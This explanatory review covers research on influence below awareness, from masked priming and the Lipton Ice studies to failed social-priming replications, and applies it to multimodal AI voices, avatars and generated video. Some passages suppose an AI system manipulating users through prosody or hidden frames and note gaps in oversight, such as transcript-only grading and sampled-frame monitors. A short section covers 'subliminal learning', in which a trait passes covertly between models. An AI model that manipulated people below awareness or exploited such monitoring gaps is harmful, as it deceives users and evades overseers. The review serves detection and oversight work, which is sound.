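# Influence Below Awareness in Multimodal AI, and Whether Human Raters Can Supervise It

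## What it means to be influenced without noticing

A person is influenced below awareness when something changes what they think, feel or do, and they did not perceive it, did not notice it, or did not connect it with the change. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the late nineteenth century. AI has widened the subject because multimodal models, which take in or produce more than text, can produce speech, pictures and animated faces, all of which carry cues besides the words. Companies pay raters to compare and score what these models produce. Whether raters could catch a cue that works below awareness depends a good deal on what "without noticing" means.

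Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant for a hotel in Lisbon. It reads out two in a warm voice, and she books the second. Perhaps the second hotel's name flashed on her phone for a few hundredths of a second before another image covered it. This is an unseen cue, because she could not have detected it. Perhaps the assistant's pitch rose slightly whenever it named the second hotel. This is an unnoticed cue, because she could have heard the rise if told to listen for it, but she was thinking about prices. Or perhaps she noticed the warm voice and still believes that she chose on location alone. This is an unrecognised effect, because she knows about the cue but not how it affected her judgement.

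Strictly, "subliminal" covers only the unseen cue. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard technical definition of a subliminal stimulus as one intense enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to be aware of having perceived it. The European Union's AI law uses the word more loosely. An audible rise in pitch is not subliminal, however distracted the listener. The threshold of awareness differs between people, and in one person it shifts with tiredness and divided attention, so a cue that one listener cannot detect may be plain to another.

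Even the strict sense has two versions. Most of the experiments that Epley and Savitsky (1999) reviewed required only that participants be unable to identify the stimulus, while the rest required that they be unable to report that anything was there. Epley and Savitsky also distinguish subliminal perception from subliminal persuasion. A person's brain may register a hidden word without any change in their attitudes or behaviour.

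Psychologists disagree about how much unawareness to require. Much of their evidence comes from primes, which are words, pictures or events that an experimenter presents first to test whether they change a later, seemingly unrelated response. Cognitive psychologists usually want the participant to be unaware of the prime itself. According to *Smelly primes*, a paper on odours used as primes, it matters little in social psychology whether people perceive the prime, so long as they are unaware of its influence. In *Definitely maybe*, Hesselmann and Moors (2015) think this looser standard helps explain why social psychologists reported many strong unconscious effects while cognitive psychologists were still arguing about whether such effects existed.

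The looser standard has another weakness. Mind Hacks' *problems with barghs definition of unconscious* (2014) objects that social psychologists who follow John Bargh treat an influence as unconscious if participants did not report it at the time, even though they may have known what swayed them and not mentioned it. The same commentary warns against using a difference between groups to infer what happened in any individual's mind. In the hotel example, if 60 of 100 people book the second hotel after hearing the warm voice, against 50 of 100 after a flat one, the voice accounts for about ten bookings, but nobody can tell which ten, including the people who made them.

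### Testing whether someone was aware

The simplest way to test whether people noticed something is to ask them, which is called a subjective test. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow used in the nineteenth century. Participants compared pressures on a finger and rated what they felt from 0 to 3. Even when they reported no awareness of a difference, they picked the right answer more often than chance would predict. But someone who says "I noticed nothing" may have seen nothing, or may have caught a glimpse and not trusted it.

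An objective test takes confidence out of the matter by making participants guess, over many trials. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* gives the usual criterion: people are objectively unaware of some property of a stimulus when they do no better than chance at telling it apart from the alternatives. The standard score is the sensitivity measure d′ ("d prime"):

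d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a "yes" when the stimulus was there, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it was not. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.50 and z(0.31) is about −0.50. Subtracting z of the false-alarm rate from z of the hit rate gives d′. Suppose an experimenter shows a word very briefly and then masks it by covering it with another image on 100 trials, and shows no word on another 100. A participant who says "yes" on 69 of the word trials and 31 of the blank ones has a d′ of 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1.0. A more cautious participant who says "yes" on only 16 word trials and 2 blank ones has a d′ of −0.99 − (−2.05), or about 1.06. The cautious participant is about as sensitive to the word as the first, despite denying seeing it on 84 of the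 100 trials where it appeared. Someone who says "yes" equally often with and without the word has a d′ of zero.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from a d′ above zero. Those who rely on objective tests take it as a sign of conscious perception, and accept only a d′ of zero as unawareness. For those who rely on subjective tests, Jimenez and colleagues explain, a d′ above zero in people who report seeing nothing is evidence of unconscious perception. In a newer design, participants make two judgements and choose the one they trust more, which sidesteps their reluctance to say "yes". One such experiment found no unconscious perception. Whenever people could tell the stimuli apart, they were also aware of them. Critics reply that people can be aware of something on the screen without being aware of the feature that matters. The dispute is still open, and some researchers hold that perception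 without awareness has yet to be shown.

The choice of test can also determine whether people appear to have seen something. *The Validity of d′ Measures* (Vermeiren and Cleeremans, 2012) showed 18 students a small arrow for 13 milliseconds and then, after a short gap, a larger arrow that masked it. The students had to report the direction of the large arrow. They took 336 milliseconds on average when the two arrows agreed and 402 when they did not, so the small arrow was clearly having an effect. The study then measured how well they could see the small arrow. In the usual test, where they named its direction and ignored the large arrow, the mean d′ was 0.62. When a plain rectangle replaced the large arrow, it was 2.04. At the shortest gap, with an immediate response, the usual test found no sensitivity that differed reliably from zero, while the version with the rectangle did. In the usual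 test, the students had tended to report the large arrow instead. The study was small and used one kind of mask, but it makes a claim that "participants could not see the prime" hard to accept without knowing how the experimenters tested them.

Many experiments now use both kinds of test. In *Subliminal Semantic Processing of Grasping Actions*, 30 participants rated their experience of a masked word after every trial, and the analysis kept only trials rated "no experience". Forced guesses were right 50.2% of the time and d′ was 0.02. These near-chance results are consistent with unawareness but don't establish it. The Bayes factor for guessing accuracy, a ratio of how well the data fit two hypotheses, was 1.01, so the data fitted "participants could see something" and "participants could see nothing" about equally well.

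Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *On the other side of the mirror*, list four conditions that a good awareness test has to meet, and the hotel booking shows how easily each one fails:

- **Immediacy.** If someone asks the woman the next day, she may have noticed the voice and forgotten it.
- **Relevance.** If the question is whether she saw anything odd on the screen, her answer will not touch the voice.
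- **Sensitivity.** A faint impression that she does not trust will come out as "no".
- **Reliability.** She may deny that a pleasant voice swayed her because admitting it feels foolish.

Immediacy comes at a price. A question after every trial draws attention to the cue, and an unnoticed cue may then stop being unnoticed.

### Terms for judging the experiments

To show unnoticed influence, a study must establish both that a cue escaped awareness and that it had an effect. Effect size measures how large that effect was. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If listeners rate the hotel 5.2 after the warm voice and 5.0 after the flat one, with a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.2, and about 58% of the warm-voice group rate the hotel above the flat-voice group's average. Cohen's d is different from d′, which measures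 how well people detect a cue.

A demand effect arises when participants guess what a study is looking for and behave accordingly, as they might on hearing a suspiciously warm voice. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. If twenty laboratories test a cue that has no effect, on average one will get a positive result by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If only that laboratory publishes, the only published result will be a false positive.

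Preregistration and close replication guard against this. In preregistration, researchers record their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, so they cannot pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. A close replication repeats a study with methods as similar as possible to the original. Hesselmann and Moors describe a case where both mattered. Ran Hassin and colleagues had reported that one subtle but visible exposure to the American flag shifted participants towards the Republicans for up to eight months. Many Labs, a large preregistered replication project, did not find the shift. Hassin's group had supported the attempt and accepted that it failed, but questioned whether it was close enough to the original to count as a direct replication.

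### What a multimodal model can emit and sense

Most of these experiments used fixed stimuli that a researcher had prepared by hand, whereas a current AI model can vary its delivery from one sentence to the next. The richest channel is prosody, which is the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of speech. GPT-Live, the voice model that OpenAI released in July 2026, listens while it talks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it can say "mhmm" while the user is speaking, and it chooses many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that developers set the model's tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions. An earlier model, GPT-Realtime-2, can speak calmly while working on a problem and cheerfully once it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence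 with new models in the API* (2026) suggests that users ask for the same announcement "with quiet confidence" and then with more excitement. Rechis and Cowen (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, describe Google's newest speech models as the company's most expressive so far.

AI systems can also present a face. Google's Gemini Live, a service for real-time conversation, can send video of a humanlike avatar in sync with its speech, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*. Decart's *Avatar Live* uses a single portrait and audio supplied by a developer to animate a face in real time, with expressions that follow the sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Audio* page lists Nano Banana and Veo as separate generators for still images and video.

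The same systems also pick up cues from the user. Gemini Live processes raw audio, and Google Cloud says the model can interpret tone, emotion and pace from it and reply in a suitably empathetic voice. Its video input is much more limited, at one frame per second, so an expression that lasts half a second has an even chance of falling between frames. GPT-Live did not accept video in ChatGPT when it launched. These are vendors' accounts of their own products. They establish that anyone with a developer account can produce the cues, but not whether a warmer voice would lead to more hotel bookings. The potential audience is large. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, though dictation involves no spoken reply.

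Both OpenAI and Google also supply transcripts, which are the obvious thing to check for manipulation, but they leave out most of what the listener heard. Gemini Live outputs speech at 24,000 16-bit samples per second, or 384,000 bits per second. At an ordinary speaking rate, the words in one second of speech take up about 120 bits as plain text. Much of the difference is inconsequential acoustic detail, but it also includes prosody, so the warm and the flat recommendation of the hotel produce identical transcripts.

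The same loss occurred in the first ChatGPT Voice, which turned the user's speech into text, passed the text to a language model, and turned the answer back into speech. 吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the first step lost intonation, emotion and background noise. Newer models process audio directly, but some of the testing still relies on transcription. For one set of safety evaluations, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes transcribing real users' audio, then generating and grading the model's response. A grader who worked from text alone would not hear whether an answer sounded soothing or seductive.

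### "Subliminal learning" is something else

AI researchers also use the word "subliminal" for an effect that involves no human perception. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

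The effect looks fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's own weights unchanged and training a small add-on. When they trained all the weights instead, the transfer disappeared. The transfer also depended on context. In one test that opened with the same standing instructions as the training, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues worked with models whose weights are public, but Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose training procedure is not public, so LoRA may not fully explain it there. In either case, the influence passes from one model to another through patterns in numbers, and a person reading those numbers would have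 no reason to adopt the first model's preference.

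## Words and pictures shown too briefly to see

James Vicary, an American market researcher, made subliminal advertising famous with an experiment he probably never ran. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he told a press conference on 12 September 1957 that he had spent six weeks that summer flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. The words went by too fast to read, yet popcorn sales supposedly rose by 58% and soda sales by 18%. Scientific American says each flash lasted three milliseconds, but Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history for the advertising trade, says 1/3000 of a second, a ninth as long.

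Britain, Australia and the main association of American broadcasters banned the technique before knowing whether it worked. Researchers tried to repeat the result and failed. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* reports that Vicary admitted to *Advertising Age* in 1962 that he had collected too little data to mean anything. Business Insider adds that the cinema's manager had never heard of him, and that the cinema was too small for the numbers he reported.

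Later attempts also failed. In 1978 a television station in Wichita, Kansas, slipped the sentence "Now call the chief" into a report on a serial killer, who stayed free until 2005. Scientific American also describes a 1991 test of self-help cassettes by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues. They gave 237 people classical music with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-confidence, and secretly swapped half of the labels. After five weeks of daily listening, the tapes had improved neither, but people thought they had improved in whatever the label promised.

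The evidence that words shown too briefly to see have any effect comes from laboratory experiments, which test only whether the words make someone press a key slightly sooner.

### How a masked-priming trial works

In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to sort numbers, pressing one key for numbers below 5 and another for numbers above it. A typical trial of this kind runs as follows:

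1. A fixation mark appears in the middle of the screen, so that the participant is looking at the right spot.
2. A row of meaningless symbols, the first mask, replaces it.
3. The prime, say "1", appears for about 40 milliseconds.
4. A second mask covers the place where the prime was.
5. The target, say "3", appears and stays visible. The participant presses a key.
6. The computer records the time between the target's appearance and the key press.

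A trial is congruent when the prime and the target require the same key, as with 1 and then 3, and incongruent when they require different keys, as with 1 and then 8. People respond faster on congruent trials, and the average difference in response time over several hundred trials is the priming effect. Other experiments use words. In a lexical decision task, participants judge whether a string of letters is a real word, and they respond faster to "nurse" after a hidden "doctor" than after a hidden "butter". In a naming task, they read the target aloud.

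Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet (2009), in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, pooled 54 studies from 1983 to 2006, eight of them unpublished. The average effect size was 0.80 for sorting tasks (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.00) and 0.47 for lexical decision and naming (0.36 to 0.59). Every participant did both kinds of trial, so these figures are the average slowdown on incongruent or unrelated trials divided by the standard deviation of slowdowns across people, not the Cohen's d that compares two groups. A large effect size can therefore reflect a very small delay. If people slow down by 10 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5 milliseconds, the effect size is 0.80 and nearly four people in five would show the effect.

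An effect that consistent is easy to detect in a small sample. Tressoldi (2012), in *Replication Unreliability in Psychology*, calculated that a typical sorting experiment, with 20 participants, had a 96% chance of detecting the effect if its true size is 0.80. The effect is also brief. Earlier experiments had found that priming by meaning weakens as the time between the start of the prime and the target increases, and in the sorting experiments that gap averaged 106 milliseconds.

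### Whether the meaning gets through

People may lean towards the "smaller" key because they understand the hidden "1" as a small number. In 2001, the psychologist Markus Damian proposed a simpler explanation. The primes in Dehaene's experiment also appeared as visible targets, so participants had many chances to learn which key went with the shape "1". After that, the shape alone could start the finger moving. When Damian used primes that never appeared as targets, the effect disappeared.

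The pooled results partly support Damian. Van den Bussche and colleagues found an effect of 1.08 for primes that doubled as targets and 0.57 for primes that did not. The effect was 1.09 for small categories, such as months or body parts, and 0.38 for large ones, such as animals. Learned links between shapes and keys therefore seem to account for much of the effect in sorting tasks, but not all of it. Someone expecting numbers from 1 to 9 might also prepare a response to each of them in advance, including those that never appear as targets, but preparing a response to every animal seems less plausible.

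Lexical decision avoids the problem, because "nurse" calls for the answer "word" whichever prime comes before it. Priming still occurred, and Van den Bussche and colleagues concluded that people can process the meaning of a hidden word. But the evidence from this task is weaker. Larger studies found smaller effects, which suggests publication bias. The average effect was 0.50 in published conditions and 0.22 in unpublished ones, and the second figure was not reliably different from zero. The signs of bias disappeared when the analysis included only unpublished results and those published after 1998. Only four of the 68 conditions reported d′, so most lack a good measure of how well participants could see the primes.

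### The Lipton Ice experiments

Changing which drink someone chooses is a much bigger effect than making them press a key slightly sooner. The strongest claim that a hidden word can do this comes from experiments that Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus published in 2006, which one of the three describes in Scientific American. They suspected that Coca-Cola had been a poor choice for earlier tests because most people think of it anyway. They used a questionnaire to choose Lipton Ice, an iced tea that people found thirst-quenching but did not usually choose first.

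Volunteers did an attention task on a computer. The screen repeatedly flashed the words "Lipton Ice" to half of them for 23 milliseconds at a time, and nonsense syllables to the others. Then everyone chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. Those shown the brand name chose it far more often, but only if they were thirsty. In a second study, the researchers used a pretext to give half of the volunteers salt drops. Among thirsty people, more than 80% chose Lipton Ice after the hidden name, against 30% without it. Among people who said they were not thirsty, about half chose it after the hidden name, against 20% without it. The hidden name therefore appeared to influence both groups, rather than only thirsty people as the first study had suggested, but thirst widened the gap from roughly 30 percentage points to 50.

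Related experiments support the same conclusion. In 2001, students shown the hidden words "cola" and "drink" became more likely to ask for a drink, but no more likely to ask for cola. A year later, viewers of a *Simpsons* episode with hidden cola cans and the word "thirsty" reported more thirst than viewers of the unaltered episode. In 2009, Christina Bermeitinger and colleagues flashed the logos of two invented brands of dextrose pill during a computer game. The more tired people were, the more they favoured the brand they had been shown. In 2011, the Lipton Ice effect appeared only in thirsty people who liked the tea but did not drink it regularly. In another experiment, which hid the brand name in film clips, thirsty viewers wanted more Lipton Ice after a funny scene from *Madagascar* and less after a disturbing one from *Trainspotting*.

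One sensible explanation for these results is that a hidden word briefly brings a brand to mind for someone who already wants something of the kind. But the list of conditions has grown with each study, which could also happen if researchers looked through subgroups until one showed an effect. None of the follow-ups was a close replication, and members of the original team ran two of the three. A shift from 30% to 80% would also be enormous for any advertisement.

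The wider literature also gives reason for suspicion. *A New Look at the Implicit Revolution*, a post on a blog about replication, analysed published studies of subliminal priming with a method that uses the strength of significant results to estimate how many other tests failed. About 90% of the published results were significant, compared with the 13% expected under the model. The most clear-cut results looked likely to replicate, but most of the set did not.

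Even the experimenters thought a hidden slogan could work only if it was short, appeared close to the decision and matched something the person already wanted. They thought it unlikely that such a slogan on television could affect a shopping trip days later.

### The trouble with selecting "unaware" participants

These experiments show unconscious influence only if participants did not see the prime, and often some of them did. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could do sums such as 9 − 3 − 4 without being aware of them. They hid the sums with continuous flash suppression. Hesselmann and Moors explain that this technique shows each eye a different image and can keep one image out of awareness for seconds. More than half of the participants saw the sums anyway, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

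Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argues that the common practice of selecting participants who score low on an awareness test lets in people who saw something. Every score reflects real sensitivity plus error, such as lucky guesses and lapses of attention. Someone who scores zero may have seen nothing, or may have seen a little and guessed badly. If most of the group could see a little, the low scorers will include many people who saw something but were unlucky. If tested again, the low scorers would on average score closer to the rest of the group, an effect called regression to the mean.

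How much closer depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The formula, which *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* applies to the average of a selected group, also works for one person:

expected true d′ = group mean − reliability × (group mean − observed score)

Suppose that true d′ averages 0.3 in the group, the test's reliability is 0.5, and one participant scores 0. The best estimate of that participant's true d′ is 0.3 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.15. Someone with that d′ would guess right about 53% of the time, which a test with a few dozen guesses couldn't distinguish from chance. The estimate would be 0 if the test were perfectly reliable, and 0.3 if its reliability were 0, in which case the participants classed as "unaware" would be as aware, on average, as everyone else.

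Shanks simulated the effect of this noise on a result. A single underlying quantity drove both awareness and priming, so priming without awareness was impossible by design. The average priming effect was 101 milliseconds among all 200 simulated participants and still 64 milliseconds among those who scored zero or less on the awareness test. A researcher who looked only at that second group would have wrongly concluded that the priming was unconscious. The same noise affects one of the pooled results. Van den Bussche and colleagues fitted a line relating d′ to priming across 58 conditions and estimated an effect of 0.44 where d′ was zero. Error in d′ flattens such a line and, when the average d′ is above zero, raises the estimate at zero, so 0.44 is probably too high.

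Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin, in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021), replied that Shanks had overestimated the problem. They reported high reliability for the awareness tests in the 2012 experiments, and argued that regression matters little when awareness and performance do not correlate. Shanks and others answered in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* that the correlation is irrelevant because the bias is in the awareness scores. The worked example supports them, since it does not involve priming. Sklar and colleagues still have a point, because if seeing the prime slightly made no difference to priming, a few misclassified participants would not create the effect. But two noisy measures can look unrelated even when they are closely linked. Low reliability is also ambiguous. If nobody could see the prime, there would be no real differences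 in awareness between people, and even a good test would have reliability close to zero.

In *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) pooled awareness tests from 16 experiments on hidden grammar, for example whether a hidden noun speeds up the recognition of another noun. On their own, nine of the experiments had found no reliable difference from chance. Together, the 328 participants in all 16 had an average d′ of 0.11, clearly above the chance level of zero. An experiment would have needed 49 people for an 80% chance of detecting that much visibility, and the largest had 39. In five of the experiments, by Lucie Berkovitch and Stanislas Dehaene, the awareness test's reliability was 0.49 at best, and the priming effects ranged from 3 to 16 milliseconds. When Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also converted response times into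 d′, the response times contained no reliably more information about the hidden words than people's guesses did. All 16 experiments came from only four papers, so the average of 0.11 may not hold for other kinds of prime.

The difference between a d′ of 0 and one of 0.11 is important for theories of consciousness but hardly matters to a viewer. Someone with a d′ of 0.11 guesses right about 52% of the time and would truthfully say that she saw nothing.

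Researchers have suggested several ways to improve these experiments. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, use Bayes factors to select only participants whose guesses provide evidence that they were unaware, rather than everyone who failed to show awareness. In *Studying unconscious processing* (2025), Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, a large group with competing theories, agreed on ten recommendations for such experiments and listed nine issues they could not settle. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes the recommendations but expects the disagreement to continue because it stems from the field's theoretical foundations.

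### A single frame in a generated video

The shortest time a video can show an image is one frame, which lasts about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames a second and 17 milliseconds at 60. The average prime in the sorting experiments also lasted 42 milliseconds, so a video at ordinary film speed can show an image that briefly. The 23-millisecond flashes in the Lipton Ice experiments were longer than one frame at 60 frames a second but shorter than two. Showing an image for Vicary's three milliseconds would require more than 300 frames a second.

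Inserting a hidden frame doesn't require AI. In 2000 a Republican campaign advertisement showed the letters "rats" for 30 milliseconds, about one frame of American television, before the rest of the phrase "bureaucrats decide" appeared. George W. Bush called it an accident, and stations soon dropped the advertisement. An AI system could choose the word and the moment to suit each viewer. An assistant helping a woman book a hotel has information about what she wants and when she is about to decide, and those are the conditions under which the Lipton Ice experimenters thought hidden words could work.

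Showing a word briefly would not be enough to hide it. In the laboratory, a dense pattern covers the prime in the same place, where participants are already looking. Van den Bussche and colleagues left out experiments in which the prime and the target appeared in different positions. In an ordinary clip, only the next frame covers the word, and a patch of blue sky would mask it poorly. A bold word that appears there for 42 milliseconds may well look like a glitch. To hide it, a video model would have to put the word where the viewer was looking and follow it with something busy, such as leaves or a crowd.

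The word could still be lost, or shown for a different length of time, before it reaches the viewer. A display that redraws 60 times a second cannot show 24 frames for equal lengths of time, so it usually alternates between holding a frame for two redraws and for three, and the planned 42 milliseconds become 33 or 50. A service that converts a video from 60 frames a second to 30 may drop every second frame, which gives the hidden one an even chance of being removed. If it is kept, it stays on screen for twice as long. Phones also skip frames when they are busy. Compression can make the word unreadable. Video files save space by storing most frames as changes from their neighbours, so a frame unlike its neighbours takes up a lot of data. When data is limited, the encoder may blur the word until nobody could read it even on a paused screen.

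A model trained on viewers' reactions could in principle learn to insert words or pictures too brief to see, without anyone intending it, but this seems unlikely for single frames. Training would have to pick up a tiny effect that depends on timing, where viewers are looking and how thirsty they are. Many video generators also use the same compressed set of numbers to represent several neighbouring frames, which favours smooth motion over a single frame that interrupts it. Deliberate insertion by a developer or advertiser is more realistic.

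Software can easily find a full-screen insertion by comparing each frame with the frames before and after it, and those two with each other. An inserted frame differs sharply from both neighbours, while the neighbours are nearly identical. A minute of video at 60 frames a second has only 3,600 frames to check. An ordinary cut between scenes does not produce this pattern, but lightning and camera flashes can, so a person should look at whatever the program flags. A small word is harder to detect, because a word covering 1% of the picture can change the average brightness by at most 1% of the full range. To find one, the program can compare small tiles of the picture separately or run text recognition on every frame.

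A check for hidden frames has to cover every frame of the version that viewers receive, including any that an app adds after the model has finished. A live avatar's stream can be checked only if someone records it. Sampling frames is not enough, because a monitoring model that took in one frame a second, as Gemini Live does, would have a one in 60 chance of catching a single hidden frame in a 60-frame-a-second video.

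## Priming behaviour with everyday words, and why most replications failed

A masked word can make someone press a key slightly sooner, but in the 1990s social psychologists claimed that words anyone could read had much larger effects on behaviour. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996), Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that students who had just worked with words about old age walked more slowly down a corridor. This kind of research is called social or behavioural priming. Participants can read the primes, so any influence would be an unrecognised effect of words they had seen. Any chatbot could attempt this kind of priming through its choice of words.

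### The walk to the lift

Bargh and colleagues individually tested 30 students at New York University, who believed they were taking a test of language skills. Each student received 30 sets of five words and had to build a sentence from four words in each set. One group's sets contained words that Americans associate with old people, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "forgetful". The other group's sets had neutral words instead, such as "thirsty" and "private". The researchers left out all words related to slowness.

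The experimenter then thanked the student and mentioned that the lift was down the hall. An accomplice in the corridor, pretending to wait for a professor, used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's first 9.75 metres. Students who had worked with the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. A repeat with 30 new students gave 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. *Elderly Priming*, a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, puts the effect sizes at 1.04 and 0.79, which are very large for a word puzzle.

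None of the 60 students thought the words had affected them. In a separate check, Bargh and colleagues randomly divided 19 students between the two versions of the puzzle, and only one saw any connection between the words and old people. The evidence from this check is limited because only about half of the 19 had any old-age words to notice.

The proposed mechanism combines two older ideas. William James wrote in 1890 that merely thinking of a movement makes a person more likely to perform it. Later psychologists suggested that people use the same mental representations to perceive a behaviour and to carry it out, which would explain why imitation comes so easily. Applied to the corridor, the steps are:

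1. Words such as "bingo" and "wrinkle" bring the stereotype of an old person to mind.
2. The stereotype brings slowness with it, although none of the words mentioned slowness.
3. The idea of slowness makes slow movement more likely.
4. The student does not suspect any influence and so does nothing to counteract it.

This is a longer chain than in the masked-word experiments, where "doctor" only has to make "nurse" easier to recognise.

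### What the experimenters expected

The most famous attempt to repeat the experiment, *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012), took place in Brussels. It tested 120 students, timed them with two hidden infrared beams instead of a stopwatch, and used experimenters who had never heard of the original study. Students took 6.27 seconds after the old-age words and 6.39 after the neutral ones, so the primed group was, if anything, faster.

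Doyen and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 50 students and ten new experimenters. They told half the experimenters that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half that they would make people walk faster. The briefing lasted an hour, and each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters knew which words each student had received.

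The original effect reappeared in the infrared-beam timings, but only with experimenters who expected it. Their students took 6.95 seconds after the old-age words and 6.52 after the neutral ones. With experimenters who expected faster walking, the times were 6.07 and 6.01. The experimenters also used stopwatches, because Doyen and colleagues had told them that the beams were unreliable. Expectations distorted the stopwatch times. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded 5.80 seconds for primed students and 6.43 for the others, a difference that the beams did not detect.

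The experimenters' expectations may also have affected how fast the students walked. Across both sets of words, students took 6.75 seconds on average when their experimenter expected them to walk slowly and 6.04 seconds when the experimenter expected them to walk fast. That difference is larger than the one between students who read different sets of words. Doyen and colleagues suspect that the experimenters changed their own pace or gestures and that the students picked this up, but nobody recorded what the experimenters did. Each expectation group had only five experimenters, so some of the difference may reflect the individual experimenters rather than what they expected.

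The Brussels experiment establishes that expectations can create an effect like the one reported in 1996, but not that they did so in the original study. Bargh and colleagues describe an experimenter who packed the puzzles in advance, picked packets at random and left the room while the student worked. Doyen and colleagues therefore err in writing that the original paper reports no precautions for the experimenter who handed out the puzzle. That experimenter could still have learned the student's condition by glancing at the sheet.

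Replication Index recounts further objections from Bargh. He argued that Doyen and colleagues had put an old-age word in all 30 sets, which could have made the theme obvious and cancelled the effect. This is unconvincing, because the 1996 paper lists 28 such words for 30 sets. He also argued that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness, which is possible. The Brussels group ran another replication to address his criticisms, and it also failed.

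Researchers had reason to doubt these effects earlier. In 1998 a Dutch team had compared old-age and neutral words and found effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant, but their paper was about something else. Schimmack pooled 15 tests of old-age priming published by 2012 and, after correcting for publication bias, estimated an average effect of 0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.71). If 0.42 were the true effect, an experiment with 30 people would reach significance about one time in five, and two such experiments would both reach it about 4% of the time.

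An earlier study by Cesario and colleagues (2006) reported that the words slowed down people who liked the elderly and sped up people who did not, so averaging the two groups together could hide the effect. Replication Index's *Individual Differences Do Not Salvage The Priming Train Wreck* (2026) objects that the study's relevant analysis had only about 67 participants.

### Hostile sentences in dozens of laboratories

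A single failed replication could be due to chance, so groups of laboratories began to run the same experiment together. They chose a study that Srull and Wyer published in 1979. Participants unscrambled short sentences, many of them hostile, such as "break his nose". They then read about a man called Donald, who did things like insisting that a waitress replace dirty silverware, and rated his hostility from 0 to 10. Participants given mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points higher than those given mostly neutral ones. But the experiment divided 96 people among 24 conditions, four in each, and Wyer later acknowledged that the published statistics might contain an error.

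In *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) repeated the main comparison with 7,373 participants in 26 laboratories. They renamed Donald "Ronald" so that participants would not think of Donald Trump. In the main analysis, which covered 5,610 people in 22 laboratories, the hostile sentences raised the rating by 0.08 points (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16), less than a thirtieth of the original effect. On a second measure, which asked about single ambiguous acts, people in the hostile condition gave slightly lower ratings.

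These participants had sat in lecture halls in groups of at least 50, and Wyer had warned that the setting might matter. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021), therefore tried again with 29 laboratories, testing nearly everyone in a laboratory. Their close replication had 2,123 participants. Their conceptual replication, which tested the same idea with different materials, had 2,579. For the conceptual replication, each laboratory wrote its own sentences and story and tried them out on local students first.

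After excluding people who had skipped items, failed attention checks or guessed the study's purpose, McCarthy and colleagues found an effect size of 0.09 in the close replication (−0.04 to 0.22) and 0.06 in the conceptual one (−0.04 to 0.15). The same data showed that men were about 8 centimetres taller than women and that keen readers had read more books, so the method could detect real differences. A very small priming effect remains possible, but McCarthy and colleagues advised against continuing to look for it with these methods.

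### Who ran the replication

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, gathered every close replication of social priming they could find, 70 in all, covering 49 different findings. The replications had an average sample of 434 people, compared with 63 in the originals. In 94% of the replications the effect was smaller than in the original, and only 17% produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

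Success depended almost entirely on who did the work:

| Replication team | Significant in the original direction | Average effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Included an author of the original | 12 of 18 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Independent | 0 of 52 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

If none of these primes had any effect, we would expect about one of the 52 independent replications to succeed by luck, with roughly a one in four chance that none would. The independent results therefore look like what we would see if the effects did not exist.

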